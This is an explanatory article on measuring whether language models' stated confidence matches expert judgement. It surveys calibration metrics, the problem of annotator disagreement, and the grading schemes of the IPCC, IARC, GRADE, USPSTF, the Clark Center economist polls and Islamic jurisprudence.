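# Calibrating language model confidence against expert grades: certain, probable and contested answers

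## What does it mean for a model's confidence to match an expert category?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often they are right. Researchers usually test a language model's calibration on questions with an answer key, comparing the model's stated confidence with the share of its answers that match the key. Many questions people ask language models have no answer key. Expert judgement is the best reference for questions such as why an empire fell or what a tax would do to wages. Experts may treat an answer as established (certain), favour it while admitting it could be wrong (probable), or support opposing answers (contested).

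Epidemiologists treat it as established that smoking causes lung cancer, so a well-calibrated model asked whether it does says yes without hedging. A model that says "some studies suggest it does" gives the right answer with too little confidence.

A model asked whether an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs should say "probably" and mention the competing explanation. Most specialists favour the impact that left the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, but some give much of the blame to volcanic eruptions in India at about the same time.

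Economists who know the evidence well disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. A calibrated reply describes the disagreement and what it depends on, such as the size of the increase and which places a study compares. Picking one side at 90% confidence would be wrong, and so would answering "50%", though the second error is less obvious.

### Confidence against an answer key

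*Verbalised confidence* is confidence that a model states in its output, as a number or in words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and machines communicate doubt, calls words such as "certain", "might" and "maybe" epistemic markers. Researchers can also estimate a model's *intrinsic confidence* from its behaviour, such as how often repeated samples agree or the probabilities it assigns to words. Word probabilities are a poor guide to belief in a claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that when a claim has many good paraphrases, each may have a low probability even if the model is sure of the claim.

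A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives at that confidence are right. If it gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, for example, it is calibrated at that level when 80 are right and overconfident by 20 percentage points when only 60 are.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. The evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights each difference by the group's share of all answers:

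ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For the 100 answers above, of which 60 are right, the ECE is 0.20. Adding another 100 answers at 60% confidence, 60 of them right, lowers the ECE to 0.10, because half the answers now have no gap between confidence and accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues measured five commercial models and found calibration errors as high as 44%.

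A model can have a low ECE without distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones. If 12% of companies default on their debts in a given year, a model that assigns every company a 12% chance of default is calibrated but useless to a lender. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with simulated cases, including a credit memo on a company whose chance of default is exactly 12.3%. It uses simulation because a real case shows only one outcome, not the probability behind it. The same problem can arise with expert grades, since a model that answers "probably" to every question might be about right on average while misgrading every certain and every contested one.

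### Three quantities that share the word "confidence"

Suppose nine of ten specialists accept a claim, each at about 70% confidence, and the tenth puts it at 40%. Then 90% of them accept the claim, but the average probability they give it is 67%. If someone builds an answer key from their majority vote, the key will list the claim as true, so a model that answers "true" can be nearly 100% confident that a grader will mark it correct. A user who takes the model's "99%" as the probability that the claim is true will be badly misled, even if the model's expected calibration error (ECE) against that key is zero.

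The model's confidence that a grader will mark its answer correct, the probability that the claim is true, and the share of experts who accept it are three different quantities. Even the specialists' 67% is only an estimate of the probability that the claim is true. In 1930, for example, most geologists wrongly rejected continental drift.

Studies of verbalised confidence mostly elicit the first quantity but describe it as the second. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) defines a model's score as an estimate of the probability that its answer is factually correct. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ties each to a range of probabilities that the answer is correct. The difference between the two quantities hardly matters when the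 question is settled and the answer key is sound.

Models may not report either quantity. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a test in which models gave a confidence for each of four mutually exclusive options, which should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from roughly 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from roughly 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The probability of a claim doesn't depend on who made it, so the reported confidences at least partly measured something other than probability.

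The third quantity comes from how researchers build keys. They often ask several people to label each item. The shares of people who choose each label form the *annotator distribution*, and the most common choice is the *majority label*. If researchers keep only the majority label, an item with 60 votes to 40 looks the same as one with 100 votes to none.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed what this does to ECE. They used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which 100 annotators apiece judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Then they scored an oracle, a predictor that outputs the exact annotator distribution for every pair. The oracle's top choice always agrees with the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But where 60 annotators out of 100 chose that label, the oracle reports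 60%, and this counts as a gap of 40 points. Its ECE came to 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model that picked the majority label only 74% of the time, got a better score of 0.14. A developer who trusted the metric would choose the worse description of what people think. (Other scores compare the whole distribution and avoid the trap.)

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports on scoring decisions in education, each labelled by three trained raters. Claude Haiku's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.051 where the raters were unanimous and 0.209 where they split two to one. The paper presents this as a sign that the model's doubt was partly appropriate. That may be so, but ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction, so the higher figure could equally come from a model that stayed confident while the raters disagreed.

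One response is to use the annotators' judgments as the standard. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines an item's "true label" as a random draw from the annotator distribution, so a model is calibrated when 70% confidence means that 70% of experts would choose the same label. This seems fair for sentence pairs, because a sentence means little more than what competent readers take it to mean. But a skin lesion, another of the paper's examples, is malignant or benign whatever dermatologists say, and a biopsy can usually show which. For lesions, the definition treats the share of experts who choose a diagnosis as the probability that the diagnosis is correct.

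### Missing knowledge, and doubt that remains when the evidence is in

A model may report 50% because it lacks knowledge that exists, or because there is nothing more to know. Researchers call the uncertainty *epistemic* in the first case and *aleatoric* in the second. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives a fair coin toss as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no further data or training would improve on a forecast of 50% heads.

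Calibration does not show whether a forecaster is uncertain because the outcome is random or because the forecaster lacks knowledge. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, compare a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair with one who faces two coins of opposite bias and cannot tell which is which. Both give heads a 50% chance, and over many tosses both are calibrated. To distinguish them, the researchers let the forecaster see one toss before predicting another toss of the same coin. The size of the change in the prediction shows how much the forecaster did not know about the coin. For the fair coin, the prediction should stay at 50%. If the two biased coins land heads 90% and 10% of the time, seeing one head should move the second forecaster's prediction from 50% to 82%.

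Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what information a person has. In Dai and colleagues' simulated worlds, a fixed rule determines whether each company defaults. The 12.3% arises only because the memo omits some of the facts the rule uses, so a reader with only the memo can't resolve that uncertainty, but someone with the full accounts could. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the popular definitions of reducible and irreducible uncertainty contradict each other. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

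Expert grades need only a modest version of the distinction, between uncertainty that the field's present evidence would remove and uncertainty that would remain after reading all of it. A model that is 60% confident that smoking causes lung cancer has the first kind, because the field has settled the question and the model could look up the answer. A model that has absorbed every study of the minimum wage may still have no settled answer to give, though new data might settle the question one day. In that case, it should say with confidence that economists disagree, because that is knowledge about the field.

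A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between different reasons for uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) used 539 questions, each written in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one so vague that the model should ask for clarification. It tested how well various measures of uncertainty separated good replies from bad, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The models' verbalised confidence scored 0.61 on single-answer questions, 0.26 on those with several answers, and 0.42 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but one number would still have to represent not knowing the answer, having several acceptable answers, and not understanding the question. Disagreement among experts, which none of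 the three versions covers, would add a fourth meaning.

### Why "contested" is not the midpoint

Experts can agree that an answer has a 50% probability, so the three categories don't fit on one scale of probability, with certain near 100%, probable around 80% and contested at 50%. For example, astronomers would all give a 50% probability that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but nobody would call the question contested.

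Two groups of ten experts can give a claim the same mean probability of 50% while disagreeing by very different amounts. In one group, all ten say 50% because they think the evidence favours neither side. In the other, five say 95% and five say 5%, so they all think the evidence is strong but disagree about which way it points. Asking a second expert may reverse the advice in the second group, but will only repeat it in the first.

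Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, treat a close relative of this case. A model looks at an X-ray and gives a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Either the scan is ambiguous, or the model cannot tell apart two sorts of scan, one that clearly needs a cast and one that clearly does not. They use a standard formula that splits total uncertainty into two parts. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean probability, where entropy is a measure that runs, for a yes-or-no question, from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at 50%. The first part is the average entropy of the separate probabilities, and the second is whatever remains, which measures how far those probabilities diverge from their mean. In their case the spread runs across scans. The same arithmetic works across experts:

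| Ten experts | Mean | Total (bits) | Experts' own doubt | Division among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Five at 95%, five at 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All at 80% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Eight at 99%, two at 5% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Experts can be sharply divided on a claim even when their mean probability for it is 80%, the same mean a "probable" claim would have. So no range of mean probabilities can identify a claim as "contested".

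Voting is not much better than averaging at distinguishing disagreement from uncertainty. If each expert has to answer yes or no, a field divided five against five will split evenly, but ten experts who are all at 50% will also split close to evenly because they are guessing. A distribution of annotators' single votes preserves more information than a majority label, but it still doesn't show whether the voters were sure.

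Giving the second field a technical name doesn't help either, and it is simpler to report the split. Even "epistemic uncertainty" is understood in conflicting ways. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner who has narrowed its beliefs to two possibilities, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. One school of thought counts this as maximal epistemic uncertainty, because the two possibilities are as far apart as they can be. Another counts it as close to minimal, because only two possibilities are left.

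In one small test, low model confidence did not mark the items people disagreed about. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compares six models with five human raters on the politeness of 498 requests. The correlation between a model's stated confidence and the spread of the raters' scores was never stronger than 0.14. The only statistically significant correlations were positive, meaning that those models were slightly more confident where people disagreed more. Politeness is a matter of taste and the raters were annotators, so the result may not carry over to economists or geologists, but it gives no reason to expect one number to express both a model's confidence and the division among experts.

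A graded reference has to record both the level of support for an answer and how divided the experts are. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a similar pair of numbers for a related problem, how sure a model's reply sounds to different readers. The mean gives the confidence readers perceive, and a second number gives how closely they agree. Applied to experts, "certain" means very high support with almost no division, "probable" means that the experts lean the same way but have doubts, and "contested" means high division, whatever the mean. If ten experts all say 50%, the question fits none of these categories, and a model should say that nobody knows.

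## Where do expert grades come from, and what does each grade claim?

Climate scientists, cancer researchers, doctors and economists have their own labels for grading claims. A label may describe the strength of the evidence, the agreement among experts or the probability of an outcome, or it may recommend what a patient should do. No major assessment body uses the grades certain, probable and contested, so anyone who wants to use expert labels as a standard for a language model first has to translate them into those three grades, and some labels have no equivalent.

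### Climate science: confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, leaves the grading to the scientists who write its reports. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them a common procedure. Scientists writing the sixth assessment still followed it, according to the caption of the IPCC's *Box 1.1, Figure 1*.

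A team of authors starts by rating the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose a level of confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". They have no formula for this choice, so two teams with the same pair of ratings may choose different levels, as long as confidence tends to rise with both ratings. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should report the two ratings without a confidence level.

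The sixth assessment gives a confidence level for some findings and only ratings of evidence and agreement for others. *Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) reports high confidence that oxygen levels have dropped in many parts of the upper ocean since the mid-20th century, but only medium confidence that human influence contributed. It gives no confidence level on whether humans have contributed to the loss of ice from Antarctica, only the ratings "limited evidence, with medium agreement".

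Likelihood is a separate scale, and it is the only one of the two with numbers:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat confidence as a probability. For example, rolling a six with a die is "unlikely" on this scale, because its probability is about 17%. Someone who has tested the die can still say so with very high confidence, because confidence depends on how well the die is understood. For the same reason, authors may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

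The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap. "Likely" extends to 100%, so when scoring a model on a claim the IPCC calls "likely", both 70% and 97% are consistent with the IPCC's grade.

Authors should normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and can then omit the confidence. In practice, authors mix the two scales. Allan and colleagues write that storm tracks have "likely" shifted towards the poles since the 1980s, with trends that vary by season, and end the sentence with "medium confidence". A reader can't tell whether the medium confidence applies to the shift or only to the seasonal pattern. In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood (2020) examined three IPCC special reports after critics complained that authors applied the scales inconsistently. Janzwood interviewed authors and found that they held two fundamentally different interpretations of how confidence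 and likelihood relate.

The sentences that carry a grade are also an unrepresentative sample of what climate scientists believe. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact without a label, as Allan and colleagues do when they call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Authors should report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern. In *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) built a dataset from IPCC sentences that end in a confidence label. It has no "very low" class because such sentences are very rare, and it leaves out findings so secure that nobody labelled them.

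A published grade doesn't show whether the team that chose it was divided. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before the discussion. Those assessments would be very useful for calibrating a model, but they aren't published.

### Cancer research: IARC's groups

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies "agents" such as chemicals, foods and occupations by whether they can cause cancer. For each review, it convenes a working group of scientists, whom IARC (2019) describes as independent experts "free from vested interests". They rate the evidence from studies of people, experiments on animals and research on biological mechanisms, then combine the ratings using rules that IARC publishes in its Preamble.

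A substance is placed in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", if there is sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in humans. Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", usually requires two weaker lines of evidence, at least one of them from people or human cells. Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", usually requires only one. In 2015 a working group put processed meat in Group 1 because it judged the evidence on bowel cancer sufficient. It put red meat in Group 2A because the human evidence was limited and the mechanistic evidence was strong.

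An International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) group describes how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, but smoking is far more dangerous. A model should therefore state with confidence that processed meat can cause cancer and still tell a user that the risk from one bacon sandwich is tiny.

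*Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs* (Schubauer-Berigan, 2019) defines Group 3, "not classifiable", mainly as a remainder, covering "all other situations not listed above". It also includes agents that cause cancer in animals through a mechanism that does not operate in humans. People often misread the grade as "unlikely to cause cancer". Many Group 3 agents are chemicals that hardly anyone has studied, but the working group that moved coffee from Group 2B to Group 3 in 2016 had hundreds of studies to consider. Those studies suggested that coffee was not a cause of several cancers, including breast and prostate cancer. For many other cancers, the working group found the evidence inadequate.

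IARC once had a label for probable safety, Group 4, which meant "probably not carcinogenic to humans". CAREX Canada, a project that tracks exposure to carcinogens, reported that the 2019 update of the Preamble removed it. The removal had little practical effect, since an earlier copy of IARC's list on the compliance website Certifico had only one of its 1,006 agents in Group 4, compared with 501 in Group 3. That agent was caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon, which IARC has since moved to Group 3.

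Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, still list all five groups as levels of confidence about the hazard to humans. That reading works for Groups 1, 2A and 2B, but Group 3 means that no verdict has been reached. An evaluator who puts Group 3 below those three on the same scale treats it as "improbable", and will penalise a model for correctly replying that nobody has established the answer.

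An IARC group is also one panel's reading of the evidence, and other panels may disagree. In 2015 IARC put the weedkiller glyphosate in Group 2A, and later that year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans. The two bodies had considered partly different sets of studies. A model that answers "probably" would match IARC's grade without informing the user of the dispute.

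### Medicine: certainty of evidence, and advice

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a method that many medical bodies share. The people who apply it are usually the authors of a systematic review or the members of a panel writing a clinical guideline. They grade how certain they are about the size of a treatment's effect:

- **High:** they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
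- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different.
- **Low:** the true effect may well be substantially different.
- **Very low:** the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers lower the grade if the studies are prone to bias, contradict each other, measure something only indirectly relevant or give imprecise estimates, or if unwelcome results seem to be missing. They can raise it, for example when an effect is very large. They grade the evidence for each outcome separately, so one drug can have high-certainty evidence on pain and low-certainty evidence on survival.

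In 2020 a World Health Organization panel found moderate-certainty evidence that corticosteroids reduce deaths among critically ill Covid-19 patients, by an estimated 87 per 1,000, but still made a strong recommendation to use them. GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, because a recommendation also depends on side effects, costs and what patients want. A model that took the strong recommendation as a sign that the estimated reduction in deaths was nearly certain would be overconfident.

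The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel of volunteer experts that grades preventive services, such as screening tests for people without symptoms. Each grade is a single letter that combines evidence and advice. Outside researchers review the evidence, then the members judge the *net benefit* (the benefits minus the harms) and how certain they are of it.

| Grade | Advice | Judgement behind it |
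|---|---|---|
| A | Offer the service | High certainty of a substantial net benefit |
| B | Offer the service | High certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one |
| C | Offer it selectively | At least moderate certainty of a small net benefit |
| D | Advise against it | At least moderate certainty of no net benefit, or of net harm |
| I | No recommendation | Too little evidence to weigh benefits against harms |

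A D can rest on better evidence than a B, so the letters are not a ranking from strong evidence to weak. In 2022 the Task Force gave a D to beta carotene supplements for preventing cancer or heart disease. Two large trials in the 1990s had found more lung cancer among people at high risk, mostly smokers, who took beta carotene. In the same statement, the Task Force gave an I to multivitamins because the evidence was insufficient to tell whether they do more good than harm. A calibrated model would advise firmly against beta carotene and say that the case for multivitamins is unproven.

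*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) converts Task Force grades to a four-level scale of support and puts both D and I at "very low". This is defensible if the claim is that the service helps people, since neither grade supports that claim. But "very low" then covers both claims that experts reject (D) and claims that they can't assess (I). Only the dataset's second label separates them, by marking D claims as false and I claims as uncertain.

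### Economics: counting votes

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), polls standing panels of prominent academic economists. Each member reads a statement, chooses one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, and rates their own confidence. Members can also give no opinion. They don't have to reach a joint verdict, so the grade is the spread of their votes.

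Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, collected 45,983 responses to 885 economic statements from the Center's US, European and finance panels between 2011 and 2026. The economists agreed or strongly agreed in 46% of responses, disagreed or strongly disagreed in 15%, chose "uncertain" in 21%, and had no opinion in the remaining 18%. Their average confidence was 5.78 out of 10, which is modest for questions about their own profession.

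In 2013 the Center asked its US panel whether raising the federal minimum wage to $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed and about a quarter were uncertain. This split is a clear example of a "contested" grade.

The self-ratings help distinguish a real dispute from an even split among members who are guessing, which votes alone can't do. But the ratings aren't probabilities, so a confidence of 6 out of 10 doesn't mean the economist gives the statement a 60% chance of being true. "Uncertain" is also ambiguous, because a member may choose it when the evidence is weak, when the evidence conflicts, or when the statement is too vague to judge.

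The panels are also a narrow sample of economists. Of the 179 experts whom Gürdal and Torul counted, 79 came from seven American universities, with Harvard and Chicago at the top. If economists at those universities share a blind spot, a near-unanimous vote may reflect it.

### Islamic law: consensus and accepted disagreement

Islamic jurists separated settled questions from disputed ones many centuries before any of these bodies existed. Scholars argue for a ruling's status from texts, methods of interpretation and the opinions of earlier jurists, and no committee issues the grades.

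*Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) describes two distinctions that Islamic jurists make. The first is between scholarly consensus (*ijma*) and disagreement (*ikhtilaf*). Jurists expect disagreement, within reasonable bounds, because the schools of law weigh sources differently. The second is between definitive evidence (*qati*) and presumptive evidence (*zanni*), which supports a ruling but leaves some doubt.

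Jurists agree that Muslims must pray five times a day. They disagree about eating crab, which the Hanafi school forbids and the Maliki school permits. A Hanafi scholar can give a firm answer to a Hanafi who asks, while accepting that a Maliki scholar may legitimately give the opposite one. Answering "probably forbidden" would misrepresent both schools. A good reply names each school and gives its ruling. Ahmad complains that chatbots tend to reduce such differences to a single answer.

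Agreement among climate scientists is evidence that a finding is true, but doesn't make it true. In classical Sunni legal theory, by contrast, the consensus of qualified jurists is itself a source of law, so it helps make a ruling binding. Jurists still argue about whose agreement counts and how anyone could confirm that all of them agreed.

### Translating the grades

The table below shows the closest match for each system. Some boundaries are judgement calls. For example, "high confidence" in an IPCC report could reasonably count as certain or as probable.

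| System | What it measures | Certain | Probable | Contested | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC confidence | Evidence and agreement | Statement of fact; very high | High; medium | Low agreement despite robust evidence | Low confidence, which can mean thin or conflicting evidence |
| IPCC likelihood | Probability | Virtually certain | Very likely; likely | No grade | "About as likely as not", which experts may all accept |
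| IARC | Evidence that an agent can cause cancer | Group 1 | Group 2A | No grade | Group 2B, which is weaker than probable; Group 3, which gives no verdict |
| GRADE | Certainty about the size of an effect | High | Moderate | No grade | Low and very low, which can mean thin or conflicting evidence |
| USPSTF | Advice, based on net benefit and certainty | A; some B, C and D | Other B, C and D | No grade | I, which gives no verdict |
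| Clark Center | Votes and self-rated confidence | Nearly all on one side, with high confidence | Most on one side, with more doubt | Large groups on both sides | Mostly "uncertain" votes |
| Islamic law | Agreement and type of evidence | Consensus; definitive evidence | Presumptive evidence | Accepted disagreement between schools | Rulings that are firm within one school and rejected by another |

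The "contested" column has the most gaps. Four of the seven rows have no grade for it, because those scales grade the strength of the evidence for a claim, the probability of an outcome or recommendations to doctors. Many claims at the bottom of these scales, graded "low" or "insufficient", are not contested, so an evaluator can't rely on those grades to find contested examples.

### Thin evidence, conflicting evidence and conflicting values

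Evidence is thin when studies are few or weak. Experts may then agree completely that they don't know the answer. Evidence conflicts when substantial studies, or reasonable interpretations of them, support different conclusions. Values conflict when people accept the same facts but still disagree about what to do.

The label "low confidence" can cover both thin and conflicting evidence, as two findings in the IPCC's sixth assessment show. *Changes to the underlying scientific-technical assessment* (Allan et al., 2021), a list of edits to the report's chapters, gives "low confidence" to long-term trends in how often tropical cyclones occur. The main obstacle is poor data, since nobody could reliably count storms over the open ocean before satellites. The document also compares two measures of global temperature, one using air temperature everywhere and the other using water temperature over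 the sea. It gives low confidence to which has risen faster in the long run, but because of "conflicting lines of evidence".

In medicine, too, the same grade can reflect different problems with the evidence. Reviewers using GRADE can rate evidence "low" because the only trial was small or because several large trials contradict one another. The Task Force can give an I because studies are missing, poor or in conflict. The explanation published with the grade usually gives the reason. The IPCC asks its authors for a "traceable account" of how they reached each finding, and GRADE reviewers note why they lowered a rating. A dataset that includes the grades but not the explanations lacks the information a model would need to learn these distinctions.

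Even perfect evidence may not resolve a conflict of values. In 2018 the Task Force gave a C to screening men aged 55 to 69 for prostate cancer with a blood test. It estimated that screening 1,000 men prevents about one death from the disease over 13 years, while some of the men who receive treatment become impotent or incontinent. Two men could accept these figures and make opposite choices, because one fears cancer more and the other fears the treatment more. A larger trial would make the figures more precise, but each man's choice would still depend on which he fears more.

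Many public questions mix a conflict of evidence with a conflict of values, and careful wording can separate the two. In its 2013 poll, the Clark Center first asked economists whether a $9 minimum wage would cost jobs. It then asked whether the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits to low-skilled workers who could find work, to make the increase desirable. The panel split evenly on the first question, but on the second nearly half agreed and about one in nine disagreed. Some who expected job losses, or were unsure about them, may have thought the higher pay was worth it. So a model asked whether the increase was a good idea should describe the dispute about jobs, then explain that the answer also depends on how someone weighs higher pay for most low-paid workers against lost work for a few.

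## How are a model's words read as a level of confidence?

After converting the experts' label into a grade, an evaluator still has to work out how much confidence the model's reply expresses. Models mostly answer in words, and the same phrase can express very different levels of confidence.

A model might write, "It is very likely that heat waves will become more frequent." *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes three ways to turn such a phrase into a number. The evaluator can look up the phrase in a list of human ratings, ask another model to rate it, or learn its value from how often the model is right when it uses the phrase.

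### From phrase to number

A *lexicon* lists epistemic markers with the probability that people attach to each. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles one with 115 markers from psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings per marker. The evaluator looks up "very likely", finds 0.853 and records 85% confidence. If a sentence contains two markers, the method averages their probabilities, because listeners tend to do the same. "I think it is very likely" therefore scores 74%, the average of 63% for "I think" and 85% for "very likely".

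A lexicon ignores the rest of the sentence, so an evaluator may instead show the whole sentence to another model and ask it to rate how confident the sentence sounds, from 0 to 100. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four models write answers at different levels of confidence, then had five people rate each of 10,000 answers. GPT-5's ratings typically differed from the human average by about 14 points (root mean squared error), while those of a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human ratings differed by about 7. So if GPT-5 rates the heat-wave sentence at 90%, human readers might well average 76%.

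Those errors would probably have been larger if the researchers had kept all the human ratings. They discarded about three-quarters for falling outside the usual range for their level of confidence, which removed much of the disagreement between readers.

A rater's own opinions can also affect its score. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises an experiment from *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), in which models gave a phrase a higher probability when they believed the statement it was attached to. People did this too, but much less. A rater that accepts climate science may therefore give "very likely" a higher number in the heat-wave sentence than in "It is very likely that the Earth is cooling", so its score would partly measure whether it agrees with the model it is rating.

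The remaining method measures how often the model is right when it uses a phrase, regardless of how anyone interprets the phrase. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define the confidence of such a phrase, or marker, as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. GPT-4o called itself "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of yes-or-no questions and was right in 20 of them, so the marker's confidence was about 65%.

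Duan and colleagues use a more elaborate version that searches for the set of values that best predicts which answers are right. It gave GPT-4o's "very likely" a value of 0.355 on science exam questions, so the heat-wave sentence would score 36%, less than half its value in the lexicon. That figure is shaky, because the same procedure gave "likely" a value of zero and "can" the same value as "very likely". These results suggest that some markers appeared too rarely to measure.

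The 36% also comes from questions with an answer key, and nobody can yet grade a forecast about heat waves. When a question has no key, the evaluator has to use the marker's value from questions that have one. This works only if the model uses the marker the same way on both kinds of question.

A confidence marker such as "perhaps" can track how often the model is right, track the model's intrinsic confidence, or convey the intended level of confidence to readers. It can do one of these without the others. If a model writes "perhaps" only when it is 95% sure, and is right in 95% of those cases, the word tracks both accuracy and intrinsic confidence but misleads readers. If a model gives the same false answer every time someone asks and calls it "certain", the word matches the model's intrinsic confidence and readers understand the level intended, but it doesn't track accuracy.

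### Do the words track accuracy?

Hedges carry some information about accuracy, but not much. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, so a hedge is a reason to check. But unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, a reader who trusted the more confident wording would pick the right one 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would manage 50%. (Researchers call this measure AUROC.)

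In a March 2025 test cited by Ulmer and colleagues, the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

Models' wording is better calibrated when the prompt tells them to hedge if they are unsure. Tao, Yeh and colleagues used their small trained rater to convert GPT-5-mini's wording into numbers on two sets of factual questions. Telling the model to hedge when unsure reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.48 to 0.34 on the harder set and from 0.25 to 0.21 on the easier one. Asking for a percentage instead gave errors of 0.29 and 0.32, so words were worse than numbers on the harder set but better on the easier one.

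An evaluator can reuse the accuracy measured for a confidence marker only if that accuracy is stable across questions. Liu and colleagues tested this with seven models and seven datasets, including general knowledge, medicine, law and arithmetic. They measured each marker's accuracy on one part of a dataset, then used it to predict accuracy on the rest of that dataset and on the other datasets. The average calibration error was about 8 percentage points within a dataset and 18 points across datasets. Asking the models for a percentage gave an error of about 17 points. A marker's measured accuracy is therefore useful on similar questions, but on different ones it was no better than asking for a number.

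The ranking of markers by accuracy also changed between datasets, so a phrase that signals higher accuracy than another on medical questions may not do so on legal ones. The average correlation between rankings on different datasets was 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A marker's accuracy mostly rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, so a phrase that was reliable on easy questions became less reliable on hard ones. Expert-graded questions are often hard, so using a marker's accuracy from an easy quiz would probably overstate the model's reliability on them.

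Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for rarely using markers whose answers are right less than 10% of the time. This criticism seems unfair because six of their seven datasets offer two to five possible answers, so random guessing would be right at least 20% of the time. A model should almost never choose an answer that it thinks has less than a 10% chance of being right.

More accurate models used confidence markers more consistently across datasets, with a correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and consistency. But this result comes from only seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently.

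### Do the words track intrinsic confidence?

A model's words can be *faithful*, meaning they match its intrinsic confidence, even when its answers are wrong. They can also be faithful even if the model doesn't use them in their usual sense. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was highly confident, an evaluator who knew this could still read its confidence correctly.

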